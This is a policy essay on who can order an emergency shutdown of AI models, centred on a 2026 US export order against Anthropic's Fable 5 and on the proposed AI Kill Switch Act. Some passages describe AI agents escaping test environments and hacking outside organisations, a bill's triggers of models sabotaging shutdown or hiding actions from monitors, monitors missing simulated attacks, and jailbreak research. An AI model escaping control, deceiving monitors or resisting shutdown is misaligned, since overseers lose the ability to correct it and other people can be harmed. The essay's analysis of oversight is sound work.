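Bradford's theory explains what a government can do with a large market. The June order depended on a different kind of power, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call control over hubs. In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), they tried to explain how the United States could punish foreign companies that had no presence on its territory.

Farrell and Newman argue that as a global network grows, newcomers tend to join the parts with the most connections because they can reach the most people there. Over time, most of the traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but the state that has jurisdiction over a hub can use it against others. It can collect information as it passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

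Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it had about 11,000 members in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank that lost access could not simply join a rival, because the other banks were all on SWIFT. The United States and its European allies could therefore cut a country's banks off from much of world finance, as long as they agreed to do it.

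Besides jurisdiction over a hub, a state needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States had such laws and agencies for finance but only partly for the internet. It could make American internet companies hand over information, but it lacked institutions that could demand that other countries be cut off.

The June order looks like an attempt to use export law to fill that gap. It is still doubtful that the law extends that far, but Anthropic obeyed within hours, so in practice the United States now has something close to the power it lacked in 2019. The settlement also creates a slight panopticon effect, because Anthropic agreed to share reports of misuse with the government.

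The theory explains the difference between home and market states well. Italy's ordinary market power let it cut OpenAI off from Italian customers, but not from customers elsewhere. The United States could reach Khan in The Hague because his email passed through a company under its jurisdiction, not because the American market is large.

The theory fits the Canadian case less well, since Canada controlled no hub and still obtained an order with worldwide terms. It also doesn't fully explain the Nayara case, in which EU sanctions led Microsoft, whose legal home is in Washington State, to cut off a customer in India. The theory could account for this if a company as large as Microsoft is within the jurisdiction of several governments at once. That seems right, but it blurs the line Farrell and Newman draw between controlling a hub and having a valuable market. Microsoft quickly reversed the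 cutoff, which also suggests that the EU's hold was weak where its own law did not clearly apply.

It is also debatable whether a frontier model is a hub. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a programmer in Madrid gets no particular benefit from other people's use of Claude. She can switch to another model in an afternoon if one is good enough. During the June outage, customers had other models to turn to. Farrell and Newman say their theory probably doesn't apply to goods with many suppliers and no shared network.

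However, looking at one company understates American leverage. Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, are also American, so a customer who switches from one of the three to another is still exposed to a US government order. The hub, if there is one, consists of these companies and the American clouds that resell their models. It would become a serious chokepoint only if the government acted against several of them together or if no foreign model could do the same work. Regional clouds may reduce some of the exposure, depending on who owns and controls them.

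Other countries can use such methods too. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a sequel in Foreign Affairs to the 2019 article, describes the United States in 2025 as learning what it is like to have them used against it. Few governments control a hub in AI models, but some control minerals or machines that chipmakers need, which gives them some bargaining power.

A home state can also protect its companies from foreign demands. American courts or officials gave Yahoo, Google and Apple some support against France, Canada and Britain. That support did not always last or settle the matter, but it made a worldwide order harder to enforce. Anthropic's foreign customers had no similar protector in June. A court in Madrid could have ruled that Spaniards were entitled to keep using Fable 5, but it could not have made the US government issue a licence, and Anthropic would have faced prosecution at home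 if it had obeyed the court.

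## Who can order an emergency shutdown, and what would it reach?

The European Union has had the legal power to recall an AI model since August 2026 but had not used it by early December. The United States has no such law, yet in June it got two models withdrawn worldwide. The table compares the American tools, including a bill in Congress, with the European one.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can stop | Penalty for refusal | Appeal |
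|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter (in use) | Risk that foreign military intelligence gets the item, or an emerging technology essential to security | Commerce Department | Transfers to foreign persons | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value per violation, whichever is more; prosecution if wilful | Courts, on very narrow grounds |
| US informal request (in use) | None fixed | Whichever officials make it | Whatever the company agrees to | None in law | None |
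| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A serious incident that has already occurred | Secretary of homeland security | Anything from one account to a whole model | Up to $20 million a day | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Recall is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Supply of the model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | EU Court of Justice |

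### What US officials can do without a new law

When Ted Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, announced their bill, they complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). "Awkwardly" is fair even if the June letter was lawful, which is doubtful. An export letter restricts who may receive a model, so it suits a danger that comes from foreign users. If a model working for a bank in Ohio started breaking into other companies' systems on its own, a letter worded like the one in June would let the bank keep running it, unless the provider again could not separate its users.

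Officials can also ask a developer to limit a release without ordering it to. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had requested it. A request before launch is less disruptive than an order after it, since nobody loses a tool they already rely on. It still affects people in every country, because they can't use a model that its developer has not released.

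But officials who make a request don't have to give reasons or set an end date, and customers have no order to challenge in court. The request is also less voluntary than it sounds, because a company that refuses has to wonder whether an export letter will follow.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July.

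Lieu's bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, the revenue test would exempt every new model. Fable 5, for example, launched in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. The wording is unclear, and the test may instead count revenue from all of a company's large models together, in which case Anthropic could qualify through its older ones. The homeland security secretary could change both definitions by rule.

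A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. It would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Failing to meet these duties could cost up to $2 million a day. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. Anthropic's customers had something like that last option in June, when Opus 4.8 remained available.

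The secretary could give an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident:

- The model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

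Only the first requires anyone to suffer harm. Under the bill's wording, a deployed model that hid one failed command from its monitor could trigger the same shutdown power as a disaster. The main safeguard is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and logs, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would have to verify the company's compliance, for example by inspecting its premises, and explain the decision to Congress. Anthropic complained in June that the government had given it no details of the danger, so a duty to explain would be an improvement, even though the explanation would go to Congress and not the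 company.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company could wait up to seven days for a first answer. Defying the order for that long could cost $140 million. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives customers no such right, and it sets no expiry date for an order.

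### Would the bill cover the events that prompted it?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the June shutdown and the summer's escape from testing, but the bill's text doesn't support this claim as well as it should.

The June order responded to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards that researchers had found in testing. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and a user tricking a model is different from a model defying its developer. The government could argue that a model helping an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. However, the bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing, and that exclusion probably covers the Amazon research.

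The same exclusion makes it unclear whether the bill would cover the summer incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's breach began inside a test and involved a model the company had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. One could reasonably reply to the first point that an agent breaking into another company's servers has left the controlled environment, so its conduct there may no longer count as testing. A court could accept or reject that argument. The secretary could not settle the question by rule, because the bill lets the secretary change the definitions of covered companies and systems but not the definition of an incident.

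### Where the American proposals stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. He will have more influence in the new Congress, as chair of the House Democratic caucus. On 1 December he said he would publish a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). Even with Democrats controlling both chambers, a bill would normally need President Trump's signature. Before the election Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, though Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

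Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed leaving the decision to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch that the developer would operate. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared the requirement was so broad that it would cover search engines and medical software. Kennedy's approach prevents a government from misusing the switch, but it relies on a company to shut down a model it earns money from.

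States have mostly regulated reporting. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days but gives no state official the power to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would, as introduced, stop states from adding new duties on incident reporting and outside audits. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

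### Would an EU recall stay in the EU?

The EU's power has looser conditions than the one in Lieu's bill but covers a smaller area. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the AI Act lets the Commission ask providers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) to comply with their basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on recalls has no such condition, although a court might expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure.

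The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

An EU recall would usually be slower than the June letter. Providers have the procedural rights in an existing EU regulation on product inspections, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That regulation gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice, which may also change any fine.

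Under the Act's wording, a recall should apply only in Europe. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "on the Union market", according to SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A provider could therefore block users in the EU and continue elsewhere, as OpenAI did when Italy acted against ChatGPT. The Act also applies to providers based outside Europe, but only if they offer their models there. Even Mistral, a French developer, could apparently keep selling a recalled model in Brazil, unless France used another law to stop it.

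A fix is more likely than a shutdown to spread to other countries, as some of OpenAI's fixes did after the Italian ban. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can negotiate with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. If the provider trains a safeguard into the model to satisfy the Commission and then gives it to every user, the EU will have changed how the model behaves even in countries where it could not order the model withdrawn.

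The fine may be too small to make a determined provider obey a recall. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while obeying the recall could cost the company up to $10 billion a year. Financially, it would do better to pay the fine, unless the Commission fined it repeatedly. Under Lieu's bill, the daily penalties could reach $1.5 billion after 75 days and would keep growing.

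The summer's incidents may lead to the first test of the Commission's powers. The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Publicly, it said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, so some lawyers doubt that it covers the incidents, which happened during tests. The people who described the Commission's plans said the companies might still have failed to assess the risks properly. An investigation would not by itself take any model off the market.

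### China and Britain

China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public there. The authorities can also have foreign services blocked.

As a home state, China could probably go much further with its own developers. But several of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so an order from Beijing would not stop the copies that people abroad already have.

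Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has stronger powers over online content. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can fine a service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block access to it in the UK. Those powers would suit a chatbot that produces illegal images better than a model that hacks. Britain might also have some influence over Google's models, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, although its owner is American.

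### Copies on other companies' machines

An order to the provider works best when the provider runs every copy. An order naming only Anthropic might also need cooperation from Amazon and Google, which run Claude for their own cloud customers. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary could probably send Amazon its own order, but only if Amazon had earned $500 million from the model in the previous year. A small company reselling the same model would fall below that threshold.

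Copies that the developer never authorised are harder to stop. If thieves stole a model's weights and ran them on rented servers in several countries, the developer could not switch those copies off. Someone would have to find the servers and persuade or compel each owner to shut the copies down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says of powerful systems in general, "There's no single plug to pull," because they run across many computers.

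In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building the control into chips, which would run only with a valid authorisation. Withdrawing the authorisation would stop any model on the chip, including a stolen one. But existing versions of this mechanism would need much better protection against tampering, and every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate. Older chips without the mechanism would presumably keep working.

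### Models inside the laboratory

A developer runs a new model internally before selling it, and the available powers cover that stage poorly. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the two models, but it did not forbid American employees to keep running them internally. The EU's research exemption may protect internal tests. Lieu's bill defines a covered system by its development cost, so an unreleased model could qualify, but the bill applies only to companies that offer "such technology" to others. If "such technology" means the same model, the secretary could not order a developer to shut down a model it had never sold.

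Much therefore depends on the companies' own controls. After its agents escaped, OpenAI began using an AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, which is a good result, although the company already knew what the monitor had to find.

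In Anthropic's published test of its own monitoring, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so they may be harder to spot than most real misconduct. Even so, the government can't order a shutdown over misbehaviour that nobody has noticed, and the 15 days that Lieu's bill allows for a report could delay an order further.

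### Why the capability can outlast the product

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer cannot shut down the copies that other people hold. Lieu's bill would require the homeland security secretary to consider how developers make weights available, but that would not retrieve those copies.

Other models also limit what a shutdown order can achieve. The United States could get Fable 5 withdrawn worldwide, but it could not give a comparable order to Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops Kimi K2.7. Anything both models could do therefore remained available.

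How much a shutdown achieves depends on the stopped model's lead over the best one still available. The order can keep a capability from a determined attacker only until a model outside the order catches up. If that takes six months, a two-year ban gives defenders roughly six months to repair their systems. For the tasks in Amazon's report on Fable, the lead was zero, since Kimi could already do them. For the abilities that only Mythos had, there was a lead, but nobody outside the companies and the government could say how long it was.

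The same order can also harm the defenders. Project Glasswing's members lost access to Mythos 5 immediately in June, while an attacker with a slightly weaker model could carry on.

These limits matter less when the danger comes from one system's behaviour. If an agent is draining bank accounts on its own, shutting it down stops the theft even if other models could do the same, unless the agent has already copied itself elsewhere. Most of the triggers in Lieu's bill concern a model's conduct, so equivalent foreign models would weaken its orders less than they weakened the June letter, which was meant to keep a capability from foreign spies.

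### Could attackers use the switch?

Some critics think a mandatory off switch would give attackers a new target. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it with the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while giving the government access to them. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit the government's access. According to the article, a kill switch would likely have the same weakness. As banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them at once.

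The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Clipper Chip gave the government a way into private messages, while Lieu's bill would have the company operate the switch, with no direct government access. Providers can already stop the models they host, as Anthropic did in less than five hours. An attacker who stole the right engineer's credentials could misuse that ability today.

But a legal duty could make the problem worse. A company that has to be ready for an order at any time may build a faster switch that more people can operate, which would also help an intruder or someone with a forged order. The secretary would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, which attackers could read. Good standards might still improve security overall, for example by recommending that two people approve every shutdown.

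Lieu and Moran's announcement does not directly address the risk of attack. Its answer is that having no reliable switch is more dangerous. In it, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down a model that slips out of control. The bill partly addresses the risk, since the secretary must consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure and may require a backup. That would limit the damage from a wrongful shutdown, whoever caused it.

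Bill Gates objects for a different reason. He told NBC News that AI systems are "not yet at the point" where they seize computers and nobody can shut them down, and he prefers mandatory monitoring. But the two measures complement each other, because a company can use monitoring to decide when to use the switch.

A government could misuse the power too. After an incident, the secretary can suspend any user who seems likely to break the law or the provider's terms of service. Terms of service forbid many things, and the bill does not clearly require that the user had any connection to the incident. The proportionality rule might prevent such a suspension, but the bill gives the suspended user no right to appeal.

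CyberScoop also asks why a foreign government would buy American AI agents that Washington can have switched off. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network replies in Lieu's announcement that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust agents more if someone can stop them. That may persuade an American hospital that fears a malfunction, but a ministry in Madrid may be more worried about who can stop them. The bill would still give the ministry's provider more protection than it had under the June letter, because it includes a duty to act in proportion and a right of appeal. But the bill would not repeal or limit the Commerce Department's power to send such letters, so Washington could use either one.

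## Should one state decide for users everywhere?

People who argued about the June order often used evidence about one question to answer another. The United States may have had jurisdiction over Anthropic even if officials treated the company unfairly. Officials can also be fair to a company and still ignore the people abroad who lose access to its model. Even an order that is unfair to the company and ignores foreign users may be right if it prevents a disaster.

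It helps to consider separately whether an order has legal jurisdiction, follows fair procedure, gives those affected a voice and produces good results. The June order does well on jurisdiction but badly on procedure and on giving those affected a voice. Its results are hard to judge because there is no public evidence that it stopped an attack.

### The case for acting alone

Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and somebody discovers how to get past its safeguards. The method may be a few lines of text that can spread around the world within an hour, putting patients in every country at risk. The provider's home state can have the model switched off that evening, and usually no other government can. If the home state first needed the consent of even a dozen others, attackers could do their damage before those governments agreed.

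Stopping a model by mistake is also easier to undo than leaving it on by mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outage costs users $50 million a day and an attack would cost $20 billion. The outage is worth it if it lowers the chance of an attack on a given day by more than

$50 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

Officials therefore don't have to think an attack is likely. A small chance is enough.

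States also routinely refuse to supply things without consulting the people who want them, as when a government blocks a missile sale. On this view, Fable 5 was an American product, and foreign customers could use it only as long as American law allowed.

Without the unilateral shutdown in June, Anthropic's own decision would have stood, not a joint decision by the countries affected. The company had released Fable worldwide three days earlier on its own judgement, and a hospital in Madrid had no more say in the launch than in the withdrawal. Dario Amodei partly concedes this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published days before the order, where he worries that AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

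Officials had grounds for concern besides Amazon's report. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that his team had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

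All this makes a good case for a short stop, but the case weakens quickly as the stop goes on. The calculation above depends on how much the order lowers the chance of an attack, which is very little if attackers can do the same work with Kimi. The need for speed also no longer justifies acting alone, since officials who could not consult London on the first evening could have done so in the second week.

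The home state does not always act first, either. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU a day later, and the US regulator, which oversees Boeing, a day after that. A home state has its own company's sales to consider, so some shutdowns might come too late if every country relied on it alone.

### What international law allows

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do elsewhere. Many states also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that threatens their security or has substantial effects at home. Anthropic is an American company that runs much of its service in the United States, so the order to Anthropic rested on territory and nationality, the two least controversial grounds. It is more doubtful whether US statutes gave the Commerce Department the power to issue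 it.

States also have no general duty to let foreigners buy their companies' products. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against US support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not accept that the US trade embargo broke the customary rule against intervening in another country's affairs. It did find that the embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries.

American export controls have caused disputes over jurisdiction when applied to people abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Its ban covered foreign subsidiaries of American firms and foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch subsidiary to deliver its goods anyway. Washington lifted the measures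 that November.

Lutnick's letter also covered re-exports, but this hardly mattered for a hosted model, because no European customer had a copy of Fable that a court in The Hague could have ordered them to hand over. The United States had to give orders to people in Europe to stop the pipeline, but it could stop Fable by ordering a company in San Francisco to do so. The rules on jurisdiction limit whom a state may command, but they hardly limit how many other people lose something as a result.

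### The order by Anthropic's own standards

On the night of the withdrawal, Anthropic said it wanted governments to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These standards deserve some suspicion because they come from a company whose product officials had just shut down, but they are fairly ordinary, and most democracies expect similar things of their regulators.

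The order was not transparent. Lutnick acted by private letter, with no published standard for when a bypass is bad enough to justify a recall. Officials had reason to keep some details from the public, because describing a working bypass would help attackers. That does not explain why they withheld them from Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw and says it had received only verbal evidence.

The record on fairness is a little better, because officials talked to the company for hours before they sent the letter. But they did not give it a proper chance to answer the evidence. They also left other developers' models alone, on the grounds that only Mythos-class models had the abilities they feared. That distinction would be fair if anyone had announced it as a rule beforehand.

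The letter was clear about who could not use the models, but Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would restore access. The British tests suggest that the general worry was reasonable, but the evidence officials relied on looks weaker. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

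Regular testing could have given officials better evidence sooner. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Axios, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), that checks just before a release will face pressure to be quick. She would rather assess the most capable models inside each company about once a quarter, since people can misuse or leak a model before its release.

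Amodei's proposal is modeled on air safety. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, subject to protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) offers lawmakers several possible limits on the power to restrict models. One would require the agency to sue to get a model restricted. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but its measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under such a rule, the government could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but it would then have had to persuade a judge, which it never actually had to do.

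Another option looks too strict for emergencies. The agency could act only on listed violations rather than its own view of the risk. One such violation would be an independent evaluator's finding that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. An earlier evaluation would have missed a newly discovered bypass, so even with a good evaluator, the agency might have to wait for a new report while people were already using the bypass.

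Anthropic's limits on the agency also protect developers much more than users. A developer could ask for quick judicial review, but a hospital that relied on the model, whether American or foreign, would have to hope that the developer did so.

### Was the government punishing Anthropic?

Amodei had reason to ask for protection against favouritism. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

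On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to back down. If he refused, Hegseth said, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

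Judge Rita Lin found in August that most of this was illegal. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), holds that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them and had denied it a hearing that the constitution required. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also thought Hegseth's threats were hard to reconcile, because they treated the company as both a saboteur and an essential supplier.

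A month later Anthropic lost a related case. The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision, made under a different law, to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude presented a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

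The two rulings are partly compatible, because a department can have wide freedom to choose what runs on its own systems but much less to damage a supplier's other business. But the judges clearly disagreed about whether the security concern was reasonable, so the Pentagon dispute is mixed evidence about the administration's motives.

The February dispute is even weaker evidence about June. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes that Anthropic was a target of the administration long before Fable, and the company's supporters understandably suspected a second round of punishment. However, a different department sent the June letter, and it wanted stronger restrictions on Claude, whereas officials in February had wanted fewer. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which they would have had little reason to do if they were only after Anthropic, and they lifted the June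 order within three weeks.

Favouritism is possible but unproven. A published standard would have helped honest officials as much as the company, because the officials could have cited the rule they were applying. Without one, any order against a company that has quarrelled with the president will look like revenge.

### Partners, adversaries and people without a vote

Two days after the order, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the risks of such models a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

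As written, the order failed this test immediately because it treated Americans differently from everyone else. In practice Americans lost the models too, so Europeans were no worse off. The unequal treatment took effect on 26 June, when Lutnick let a list of US institutions use Mythos 5 again. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the EU had negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in early June. ENISA lost that access within days. After 26 June, a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an American bank on the list but not at ENISA.

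The order also treated partners and adversaries alike, since the British institute that tests AI models needed a licence just as Russia's military intelligence did. Three days before the order, the institute's staff had reported a partial bypass of Fable. Such restrictions weaken the evidence and trust that countries need in a shared crisis, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

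Christakis adds that nationality is a poor guide to danger, since the order applied to a French person defending a power grid but not to an American criminal. He cites a former US official who called it "absurd" that Washington allowed advanced AI chips to go to China while barring Canadians in the United States from a leading model.

The government could answer that every additional foreign user gives spies another way to reach the model. Officials had already objected to a South Korean member of Project Glasswing over suspected ties to China, and even a friendly country's telephone company may have weak security. These risks are a sensible reason to check foreign organisations before they get Mythos 5, but not to treat ENISA as an unknown. The department could have issued a licence for ENISA among its first.

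Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips and chip-making equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. A country outside the coalition could complain of discrimination, as Regnier did. So Anthropic and the Commission both accept treating some countries differently, and disagree with Washington mostly about which group its allies belong in.

Another complaint is that foreign users had no say in the decision. A programmer in Madrid could not vote for the officials who made it, and an American court would probably have given her little help. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US constitution.

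Some political theorists think that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, who defended this idea in 2007, accepted that it would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, which seems a good reason not to apply it strictly. Others would give a say only to people whom a state coerces. By that standard, the programmer has a weak claim, because the United States gave its order to Anthropic, not to her. An Indian engineer in Seattle has a stronger claim, because he lives under American law and can't vote.

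She and the programmer could be consulted without being given a vote. Washington could have warned allied governments with a few telephone calls on the evening of 12 June, and those governments could have sent back whatever their own testers knew. Sharing the decision itself would be much harder.

### Was this a switch aimed at Europe?

Many European politicians saw the order as an act against their countries. In reactions that Rennolds collected in *'Wake-up call'*, Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Édouard Philippe, a former centre-right prime minister, both treated AI as something a nation must control for itself. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote: "I want my #Anthropic Claude Fable 5 back!" Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model. Fable had been out for only three days, so few of those hospitals can have depended on it yet.

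The British government talked mainly about its own capabilities. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies had become a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that Britain aimed to supply technologies "that no one else can do without" (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). Supplying them would give Britain bargaining power, but it doesn't answer Kidron's question about hospitals and schools.

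The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, went further in *Dependence Day?* (2026). On 15 June, it called the suspension the "materialisation of the 'kill switch'" and described it as a deliberate measure against non-Americans, partly to stop Chinese laboratories from copying the models. It placed the order in a series of earlier cut-offs, including that of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. Another of its examples is weaker, because Adobe announced in 2019 that it would cut off its customers in Venezuela over US sanctions but received a licence from Washington to continue before the deadline.

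Christakis thinks the Council's reading is wrong. Officials first asked Anthropic to pull the models for everyone, which would make little sense if they were singling out Europe. He thinks they turned to an export control only because it was the quickest tool. Lutnick later reportedly said that taking the models offline was the goal. His remark came out after the Council's note, and it fits Christakis's account much better than the Council's.

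If Christakis is right, Washington cut off its allies without meaning to and apparently without thinking much about them. That is reassuring about American intentions in June, but less reassuring to a country worried about the next order. An ally can try to deter a deliberate attack by threatening to retaliate, but it is much harder to deter an official who is in a hurry and isn't thinking about allies at all.

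### Building an alternative

Europe had planned much of its response before the order. On 3 June the Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes proposed laws on chips and on cloud computing and AI. According to Nolan, it aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to attract about €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission had yet to confirm where the money would come from.

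The proposed rules on government purchasing are milder than the word "sovereignty" suggests. About 10% of government cloud contracts would be subject to a strong European standard, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

More data centres would give Europe somewhere to run its own models, but they would not protect users from a US order if American companies used them to run American models. The French Council says that hosting models in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off. It wants public bodies to favour European suppliers and governments to reserve computing power for European research. It also saw a chance to recruit foreign engineers at American companies, who had just learned that Washington could lock them out of their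 own employer's models.

Researchers disagree about whether Europe can build a competitor. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chip design. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could develop anything to compete with Mythos. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says that Mistral, the leading European developer, has fallen far behind, and that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity to catch up.

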